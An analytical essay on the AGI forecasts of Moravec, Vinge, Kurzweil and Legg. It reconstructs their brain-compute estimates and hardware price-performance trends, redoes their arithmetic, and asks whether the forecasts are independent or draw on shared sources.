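# The late-2020s AGI forecasts of Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg: shared sources and independence

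## The four dates and the calculation behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about when it will arrive, and four forecasts come up repeatedly. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg published them between 1993 and 2009, and all four give dates in or around the 2020s. This agreement, which people sometimes read as confirmation, is good evidence if each man worked from his own evidence, but it may amount to a single forecast if they took the same numbers from the same few books.

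Moravec worked at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote vision programs for robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he predicted that cheap computers would become fast enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Besides AI, he would have counted computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain.

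Kurzweil said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Ray Kurzweil*, that he first made his forecast, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

In 2009, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Legg reviewed his own predictions in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year (the mode) for "roughly human level AGI" and 2028 as the probability-weighted average (the mean). The mean is later because he put some probability on the 2030s. He has hardly changed his forecast since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gives even odds for 2028, where "minimal AGI" means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

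| Forecaster | Year of statement | Event forecast | Date or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Hardware for humanlike robots, in cheap machines | 2020s |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | by 2029 |
| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |

The third column matters as much as the fourth, because the forecasts agree more closely on dates than on events. A computer could reach the speed Moravec specified without being able to do anything of interest, and a program could converse competently without being smarter than everyone alive.

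### The terms in the forecasts

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in a 1950 paper. Judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people, without seeing them, and the computer passes if the judges cannot reliably pick it out. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled in most of the details, which Turing had left open, for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who thinks no machine will pass by the end of 2029. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a pool of 524 forecasters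 put the chance of a pass at 85%.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit. In the 1950s John von Neumann applied the word to technology, which he thought was accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge used it more narrowly, to mean essentially the arrival of minds greater than human ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil uses it to mean technological change so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. He puts it at around 2045, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of his best-known book by the research group AI Impacts. The two men's dates for "the Singularity" therefore differ by fifteen years or more. Their forecasts are close only if Vinge's date for superhuman intelligence is compared with Kurzweil's date for a machine passing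 the Turing test.

The forecasts use different units. MIPS, or million instructions per second, counts the elementary steps of a program. FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, which is most of what scientific supercomputers do. Kurzweil uses the looser cps, or calculations per second. Moravec's figure for a human brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil's is 10^16 cps in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. Legg's post gives FLOPS for the fastest supercomputers and for a desktop PC with two high-end graphics cards, but has no figure for the brain's speed.

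These units have no fixed conversion rate, because a machine's speed depends on the task. Moravec gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It matched a 3-million-MIPS machine at chess but only about a thousand-MIPS machine at anything else.

Moore's law is the trend people most often name when they discuss these forecasts. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, noted in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Moravec and Kurzweil instead tracked price-performance, which is how much computing a fixed sum, usually $1,000, buys. Price-performance rises when chips improve, and also when engineers find a better way to arrange the same chips. One can also trace it back to mechanical calculators, which predate transistors.

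Moravec plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and found that computing power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Both concluded that the rate of growth was increasing.

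The choice of measure let Kurzweil expect Moore's law to end by 2019 without changing his forecast, since he thought some new kind of device would replace transistors as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. Moravec had similar hopes for components that exploit quantum effects. Vinge's forecast was more openly conditional. *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), his notes for a talk, lists the Singularity as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential growth in hardware lasts long enough to produce humanity's successors.

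### From a brain to a date

With a price-performance trend in hand, the calculation is short. Estimate how many operations per second a brain performs. Find out how many $1,000 buys today. Divide the first figure by the second to get the gap, work out how many doublings would close it, and multiply by the time each doubling takes:

arrival year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain speed ÷ speed that $1,000 buys in the starting year)

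The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings. The result is the year of hardware parity, when a cheap computer is as fast as the brain is assumed to be.

Suppose, in round numbers, that $1,000 bought 10^9 operations per second in 2000 and that a brain performs 10^15, midway (in powers of ten) between Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months, closing the gap takes thirty years, until 2030.

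Now vary the two inputs that people actually disagree about.

| Brain speed (operations per second) | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 10^15 | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 10^16 | 2023 | 2035 | 2047 |

The forecast date is less sensitive to the brain estimate than to the doubling time. Nobody knows what the brain's "operations" are, let alone how many it performs, but the date depends on the logarithm of the estimate, so a tenfold error shifts it by only 3.3 doublings, or five years at the middle rate. For the same reason, the mismatch between MIPS, FLOPS and cps matters less than one might fear. The doubling time multiplies the whole result, and going from one year to two moves the middle row by two decades. Two forecasters whose brain estimates differ a hundredfold can therefore still land within a few years of each other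 if they use the same growth curve.

The formula also treats the doubling time as constant. If it keeps shrinking, as Kurzweil believes, the same starting point gives an earlier date. Legg had been sceptical that it was shrinking. After compiling his own data on supercomputers, he saw some evidence that it was, though he doubted that this would last much longer.

Moravec's date also depends on his argument that humanlike machines make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. That would put parity around 2008, but he set this date aside because nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Requiring a $1,000 price moves his date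 to the 2020s, so this economic judgement adds some twenty years to the forecast.

### The step that is missing

The formula has no term for software. A computer as fast as a brain would still need a suitable program, so the forecasts also require a reason to expect that program at about the same time as the hardware. Each of the four men addressed this.

By Moravec's account, the computers AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as machines got cheaper, and AI stagnated. In the 1990s the power available to each program began to double yearly, and programs could soon read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. He inferred from this one episode that the abilities of AI programs grow with computer speed. But his doctoral adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the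 field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection to Moravec's argument in the 1998 peer commentary carried by the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, Hanson asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the rest? The question is a good one because anyone who calls that proposal silly must accept that progress depends partly on researchers' ideas, which do not double every year.

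Moravec also expected human-level ability to arrive later than the hardware. He compared human skills to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, and he expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century", or around 2050. His 2020s date is for the hardware, so citing it as an AGI forecast leaves out the twenty years or so that follow.

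Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He still kept 2030 as his outer limit.

Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected neuroscience to supply the rest. He argued that brain scanning was improving exponentially, so researchers would be able to copy the brain's methods in time. AI Impacts objects that he never puts this progress on the same scale as the hardware or measures it in years. Knowing that progress is exponential is not enough to predict when the work will be finished.

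In 2009, Legg thought computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He pointed out that more computing power helps there too, because it speeds up the search and lets a less elegant algorithm do the same job. His date for finding the algorithms was an informed guess based on what he had seen of neuroscience and machine learning.

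### What independence means

Two forecasts are independent when one being wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong. Suppose four honest, careful neighbours tell you that it is noon. You can be fairly sure of the time if each looked at his own watch. But if they all looked at the church clock, you know only what that clock showed, and asking a fifth neighbour who also looked at it will not help.

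Forecasters can come to depend on a common source in several ways, most obviously by reading each other. Vinge cites an earlier book by Moravec for the hardware trend. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil thanks Moravec as one of the expert readers who checked the book's science. Legg told TIME that he made his prediction after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. This doesn't prove copying, since someone can read a forecast, test it against other evidence and find that it holds up. But two people who have never heard of each other can also make the same mistake if both extrapolate the same growth trend and the trend changes.

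People can also agree because of who gets asked. In a comment on Legg's 2009 post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that others with similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would not give such similar dates. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI and thought about the exponential growth of computing had roughly similar estimates, and he granted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT scientist with strong credentials in both fields, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with building AGI. That may have been a fair judgement of cognitive science, but it meant that the people whose agreement Legg could report already shared his view of which evidence mattered.

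## Moravec's estimate from the retina and the price of computing

Moravec was making this kind of calculation long before the other three published their dates, and two of them drew on his work. Vinge cites his 1988 book, and the source notes for Kurzweil's chart of computing history, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, list Moravec's data on old computers. A mistake in Moravec's numbers could therefore have spread to Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts.

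### From the retina to the whole brain

To put a brain and a computer on one scale, Moravec needed a piece of nervous system that does a job a computer can also do. In his 1998 paper Moravec chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or some movement there. Robot vision programs also pick out edges and movement, and Moravec put their cost at about 100 instructions per detection. The rest is multiplication:

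- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS for the brain, or 10^14 instructions per second

The figure for the retina is the firmest of these because it compares two systems that do nearly the same work. The last line relies on a much bigger assumption, that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, whatever it is computing. The ratio of 100,000 between their volumes is also a very round number. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the brain would be only 30,000 times larger, so his ratio requires a retina of about a third of that area.

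Moravec's experience with robots covered only the low end of the scale. One MIPS was enough to track a white line, and 100 MIPS to follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicles did. He thought 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find objects in clutter, since programs could already do it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. He had no data beyond that, and his figure for the brain is 10,000 times higher.

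### Deep Blue and the synapses

Moravec thought Deep Blue supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. It examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying the two gives about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, so this result is consistent with the estimate if Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible.

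This is weak support, because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the retina calculation had given 10 billion MIPS, the implied efficiency would have been about 1/3,000, which sounds no less plausible for an animal that did not evolve to play chess. At most, the match counts against brain figures below 3 million MIPS. Even that assumes that Kasparov's play took as much computing as Deep Blue's, which relied on brute speed to look ahead an average of fourteen half-moves.

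His other check at least uses different evidence, since it starts from memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Moravec observed that computers have historically had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, a ratio that again gives 100 million MIPS for the brain. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of what emulating a brain would take, agreed in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that one byte per synapse fits the experience of people who model neurons.

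The weakest part of Moravec's estimate is the ratio of memory to speed, which he explains with the example of the Macintosh. The 1984 model, at half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, seemed fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and was intolerably slow. Buyers settle near one megabyte per MIPS because they like a machine that can run through its whole memory in about a second. Moravec concedes that other equipment departs widely from the ratio. Video processors have far more speed than memory, and time-lapse security cameras the reverse. He thought computers had this ratio because they work at a human pace, and so expected it in brains too. But people do not go through all their memories once a second, so I see little reason to expect the same ratio in the brain.

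### Objections to scaling up

Sandberg doubted that the retina is representative of the rest of the brain, because it is highly optimised, repetitive and flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also thought Moravec should have compared neuron counts instead of volumes. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too small. In fact, the smaller multiplier lowers the estimate to 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

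Sandberg's other estimate does come out higher. It is based on cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons that seem to act as units. With 100 million columns, each linked to about 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 spikes a second and each spike takes one instruction to process, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. One reviewer's estimates, correctly calculated, therefore range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that range shifts the date of hardware parity by about twenty years.

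Moravec defended scaling by brain volume on the grounds that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one of twice the size, so the number of neurons means little. He admitted that the retina could mislead in either direction, and gave no way to tell which. Sight matters so much, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high. Or the need for transparency may have limited the retina's computing, which would make his estimate too low.

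He was more confident in rejecting estimates that count spikes, writing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." His own figure works out to only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec says in the paper that this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, because a real one can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was counting on very efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons, just as a 100-instruction edge detector does the retina's work without imitating its cells.

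This also answers Paul Hughes, another commenter, who suggested that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, might contribute to the brain's computing and raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Whatever happens inside its cells, the retina outputs signals about edges and movement, and a 1,000-MIPS computer can produce those too.

This works for the retina because engineers know what the retina computes. Nobody had a comparable description of most of the cortex, and a programmer cannot write an efficient substitute for an unknown function. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the problem the same year in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He accepted that 1,000 instructions per neuron might eventually be enough, but warned that if engineers have to build a whole brain before they can find the shortcuts, the shortcuts will reduce the computing needed only after human-level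 AI already exists.

In partial reply, Moravec noted that the best text and speech recognisers of the 1990s learned from examples, because they had more parameters than a programmer could adjust by hand. Learning might therefore find the efficient programs that nobody knew how to write. Even so, his estimate of 100 million MIPS assumes that such programs will be found. Without them, a machine would need far more computing power.

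### Why a brain had to cost $1,000

David Villa was one of two critics who objected to the $1,000 limit that had moved Moravec's date from about 2008 to the 2020s. He argued in the commentary that it would be worth spending $20 million just to prove that human-level AI is possible, and that a little more money might buy a machine smarter than people, which could then help design cheap successors. Moravec thought the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that no one in power saw enough need for it. He compared AI to atomic physics, which was an oddball interest with little support until the atomic bomb. Because computers were improving so fast, he preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" to campaigning for a crash project.

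He also calculated for Hanson how little difference it would make to spend more on computers for each researcher. In his example, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year, so they succeed in year 20. If all but ten were fired and the savings went to supercomputers for those who remained, the hardware would be ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time.

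Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, thought Moravec's $1,000 threshold was far too low. A $1,000 "brain" that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and it could earn several hundred times that. She put the break-even price nearer $1 million, which brings Moravec's date forward by a bit over a decade. Her arithmetic seems sound. A $1,000 limit makes sense for a mass-market household robot, the product Moravec hoped would fund AI research, but an employer would pay much more for a machine that does a skilled job.

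At 2015 prices, computing power equal to Moravec's brain figure cost about $3 an hour, and it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Grace concluded that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have happened. Either the brain needs more computing than he thought, or software was a bigger obstacle, and the prices alone cannot show which.

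### Redoing the sum

Moravec published his price data in an appendix table that runs from hand calculation in the 1890s to a Gateway personal computer of 1997. For each machine it lists the price in 1997 dollars and the speed in MIPS. Dividing speed by price puts very different machines on the same curve. The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 cost $10 million and the Apple II of 1977 cost $1,300, yet they offered almost the same computing per dollar. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), the caption to the chart in his book *Robot*, credits a New York University class with the entries for 1987 to 1994.

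Moravec doesn't show how he arrived at the 2020s, but readers can redo the calculation from the table. The 1997 Gateway cost $2,950 and ran at 350 MIPS, or 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 requires an 840,000-fold increase, or 19.7 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Hardware parity at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Moravec's figure for the late 1990s | 2017 |
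| 16.5 months | Best value in his table, 1990 to 1997 | 2024 |
| 18 months | Moravec's figure for the 1980s | 2027 |
| 24 months | Moravec's figure for the post-war decades | 2036 |

Moravec's stated "present rate" of one doubling a year gives 2017, but he forecast the 2020s, which needs a doubling time of 14 to 20 months. He probably allowed some extra time, because he goes on to ask whether the pace can last "another three decades", which would end around 2027. His table also suggests that yearly doubling was an exaggeration. The best machine of 1990 offered 3.5 MIPS per $1,000, and the figure reached 119 seven years later, a doubling every 16 or 17 months. That rate gives 2024, which is within his forecast.

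About half of those doublings relied on technology that no factory was yet making. Moravec expected existing methods to last another decade and yield chips of more than 100,000 MIPS, and he hoped quantum components would supply the remaining thousandfold increase. His confidence came from the 1970s, when experienced engineers warned that chip features could not shrink much below 3 micrometres and the industry then sped up. This is a fair reason to discount such warnings, though it does not guarantee that the industry will overcome later limits.

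The price trend in the 1998 paper held up reasonably well for the next fifteen years or so. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* finds that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every four years from 2000 to 2014, a doubling about every 14 months. Grace put the 2015 price of a billion FLOPS at $3, against about $1 on Moravec's curve. She converts his brain figure to 3 × 10^13 FLOPS, which would have cost $90,000 at that price. A tenfold improvement every four years would bring that down to $1,000 in about 2023. But these series are not all independent evidence, because AI Impacts notes that the economist William Nordhaus and other compilers took much of their historical data from Moravec.

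### Raw power in the 1970s

Moravec first made the argument as a graduate student at Stanford. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he claimed that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow, and he reached that number in two ways.

Moravec based one estimate on vision. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations in sequence to each million-point image and processes ten images a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

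Moravec's other estimate used information theory. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. He rated the PDP-10 at about 8.5 million bits a second. The ratio is nearly 5 million, which he rounded to "about a million". This method counts the firing of individual neurons, and he later rejected a similar count by Sandberg.

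He wanted more computing power partly because of his own research. In a popular version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he described his program for steering a vehicle by television camera. The program took several minutes to process each frame, so testing one change could take hours, and he had to leave many promising ideas untried.

Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, so that $1 million would buy human equivalence in about 1986. His later table rates the PDP-10 at 0.655 MIPS, so the million PDP-10s he equated with a human come to 655,000 MIPS. The best value listed for 1986 is a $500 personal computer at about half a MIPS. At that price, $1 million would have bought roughly 1,000 MIPS, some 600 times too little.

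McCarthy replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power. He also noted that, by Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process one large picture in 160,000 seconds, about two days, and that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If vision lacked only speed, McCarthy argued, Moravec should have been able to show a slow machine understanding one picture.

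That argument still seems right to me as far as it goes.

 

Slow computers can still hold back research, since a researcher who waits two days for each picture cannot learn much from his mistakes. But knowing that computing power limits the pace of research is not enough to predict the year the work will be done. Moravec never accepted that existing machines were enough. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he allowed that this might seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

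### The dates of 1988 and 2009

Moravec's most quoted forecast comes from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which put the requirement for a humanlike computer at 10 teraops (10^13 operations a second, or 10 million MIPS). He expected that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers would reach it by 2030. The two prices differ by a factor of 10,000, so a gap of twenty years implies that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months.

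| Year | Computing power of a brain | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 0.7 million MIPS (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million | about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2009 | 100 million MIPS | a home computer | about 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose more than tenfold between 1976 and 1988 and tenfold again by 1998. The second increase alone would have delayed by several years the date when he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain, but he had also concluded that computers were improving faster, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. His date therefore stayed stable between 1988 and 1998 partly by luck.

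Moravec pushed his date back in 2009. Grace quotes an article from that year in which he wrote that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990, that a home computer now ran at about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. He still expected robots to surpass human intelligence well before 2050. If the home computer cost about $1,000, computing power at that price had doubled only every 22 or 23 months since 1997, much slower than once a year. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found 2015 prices close to Moravec's old curve. The two probably differed because Moravec was describing a typical home computer, while Grace was pricing the cheapest arithmetic on sale, which graphics chips had made much cheaper.

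### The AGI date that others gave him

Moravec's reputation as a failed forecaster comes mostly from the 2010 date. In a 2021 essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used him as an early example of bad forecasting from biology. According to a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, copied on the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, Yudkowsky claimed that Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. The sentence in *Mind Children* is about when a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough for this. Elsewhere in the book, Moravec writes of "human equivalence in 40 years", meaning about 2028. He also describes robots 50 years ahead as far better than people at reasoning and about equal to them in perception and movement, which points to the late 2030s.

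Moravec's own writing makes it easy to confuse his date for the hardware with a date for AGI. The 1998 paper opens with the claim that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' hardware. In his exchange with Hanson, the researchers produce full AI in the same year their computers reach 100 million MIPS, and he told Villa to expect AI "around 2020". Yet in the caption to his price chart, he claims only that the trend would make humanlike robots possible "before the middle of the next century". His letters offer support for quoting his 2020s date as a forecast of AGI, but the paper itself gives that date for computers.

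He made one shorter-range forecast that tests whether ability follows hardware. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make possible robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. According to a later slide on his website, *AI's Sudden Boil*, the power available to AI programs did rise a thousandfold, from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. But in 1998 he told the commentator Włodzisław Duch that robots had not yet reached the level of a lizard, and that he expected them to do so by 2010.

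## Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge had the idea of the Singularity before Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge traced the idea to a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if people ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He wrote about this in a 900-word piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine.

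The dictionary also quotes about a tenth of the *Omni* piece, and that passage contains no year. In it, Vinge wrote that we will "soon" create intelligences greater than our own, and that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. This implies only that he expected superhuman intelligence before about 2083, though he may have been more exact elsewhere in the article. By the time he gave a range of years, in 1993, he was citing Moravec.

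### The forecast and its footnote

In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve in the last few decades". He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based "largely on this trend". He cites only *Mind Children* for the curve.

Vinge gives no brain-compute estimate, starting speed or doubling time, so readers can't redo his calculation as they can Moravec's. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, drops both the word "largely" and the reference for the curve. This makes the forecast seem to depend on hardware alone, though the magazine may only have been trimming the text.

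Vinge gives the years 2005 and 2030 in parentheses right after his forecast. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The deadline for a forecast of "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it, so Vinge named calendar years to avoid what he called "a relative-time ambiguity".

Vinge's essay contains a good example of what Platt complained about. It quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. When Vinge wrote in 1993, seven years of the century remained. He criticised Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequences of such a machine, but did not comment on the date.

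Fixed years make a forecast checkable, but they don't remove the suspicion behind Platt's remark, which is that people tend to put human-level AI a few decades away whenever they are writing. Researchers have since looked for this pattern in collections of forecasts. Vinge's years also don't quite match his own words. Thirty years from the 1993 symposium is 2023, seven years before the end of his window. Elsewhere in the essay he wishes he were looking at these events from a thousand years' distance "instead of twenty", which points to about 2013.

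### The workshop at Thinking Machines

Vinge cites *Mind Children* again when he asks whether the Singularity might never happen. There he describes an August 1992 workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. He credits his account to a personal communication from Kurt Thearling. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist outside biology but argued about how much computing power a brain has.

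| View at the workshop | Gap between 1992 computers and the brain | Hardware parity |
|---|---|---|
| A minority | at most a thousandfold, for the largest machines | by about 2007 |
| The majority, agreeing with Moravec | ten to forty years | 2002 to 2032 |
| Another minority | perhaps ten-billion-fold | about 2042 |

The table converts the minorities' gaps into dates using an 18-month doubling time, the rate implied by Moravec's 1988 dates. Vinge did not make this conversion himself.

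The more optimistic minority was probably closer to Moravec than it appears. Moravec's paper for the symposium where Vinge spoke, printed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), repeats his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power and equates it with ten thousand Cray-2 supercomputers. The Cray-2 dated from 1985, and the largest machines of 1992 were faster, so Moravec's figures also put those machines at roughly a thousand times less powerful than the brain. A date of about 2007 also fits his expectation that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010. The minority may have differed from the majority mainly over how expensive a computer to consider.

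The other minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, and Vinge cites two papers for this view. One models the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside a cell, as a computer. Microtubules are part of that scaffolding, so this is essentially the objection that Hughes put to Moravec in 1998.

Moravec's range of ten to forty years, counted from 1993, runs from 2003 to 2033. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside it, but Vinge never says he derived his window by trimming Moravec's range. He reports the workshop well after he gives his years, to show that people who believed in machine intelligence still disagreed about the hardware.

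There is also reason to doubt it, since Vinge expected software to lag behind hardware. If hardware parity might not come until 2033, allowing time for software would have put the end of his window well past 2030. The window is more likely a rounded judgement made with *Mind Children* in mind.

The workshop doesn't independently confirm Moravec's estimate, because the majority accepted his figure and Vinge doesn't report that they worked out their own. Vinge joked that one could guess the participants' sympathies from the workshop's title. Still, people who worked on machine intelligence debated the estimate and mostly kept it, which gives it some support.

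### Why Vinge's window is earlier than Moravec's

Moravec and Vinge both gave keynotes at the 1993 symposium, where Moravec's dates were later than Vinge's. In his paper, as NASA printed it, Moravec expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040 and, after 2050, machines that could replace people in every essential task. According to the notes of a workshop he led, machines would become more intelligent than their creators between 2030 and 2050. The note-taker, Marc Millis of NASA, equated this with the event Vinge had called the Singularity the day before.

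Vinge's window therefore ends in 2030, the year Moravec's begins. Vinge took the hardware curve from Moravec but not the date. He doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that he also counted superhuman intelligence reached by his other three routes (networks, close links between people and computers, and biology), while Moravec was forecasting robots.

Vinge thought AI was probably not the easiest of the four routes to superhuman intelligence. He argued that improving people through better tools and networks, which he called Intelligence Amplification, had a head start because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of the projects he listed and might bring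 about the Singularity "before anything else".

Vinge saw the existence of several routes as another reason for confidence that the event would occur. That reasoning is sound if the routes can fail separately, but in his account they mostly can't, because all except the biological route depend in large part on better hardware. He later withdrew that exception, noting in comments written in 2003 that the biological route also depends on computer hardware, though indirectly (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with those comments). A stall in hardware would thus have delayed all four routes. Having several routes does give some protection against software trouble, since a person with a good computer needs much less software than a machine that thinks by itself.

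Including so many routes also makes the forecast harder to check. Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and by 2003 Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players. A strong team might beat any unaided player, yet hardly anyone would say that the human era had ended. Vinge's account of the consequences gives a better test. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to make progress much faster and to create still more intelligent successors at shorter intervals.

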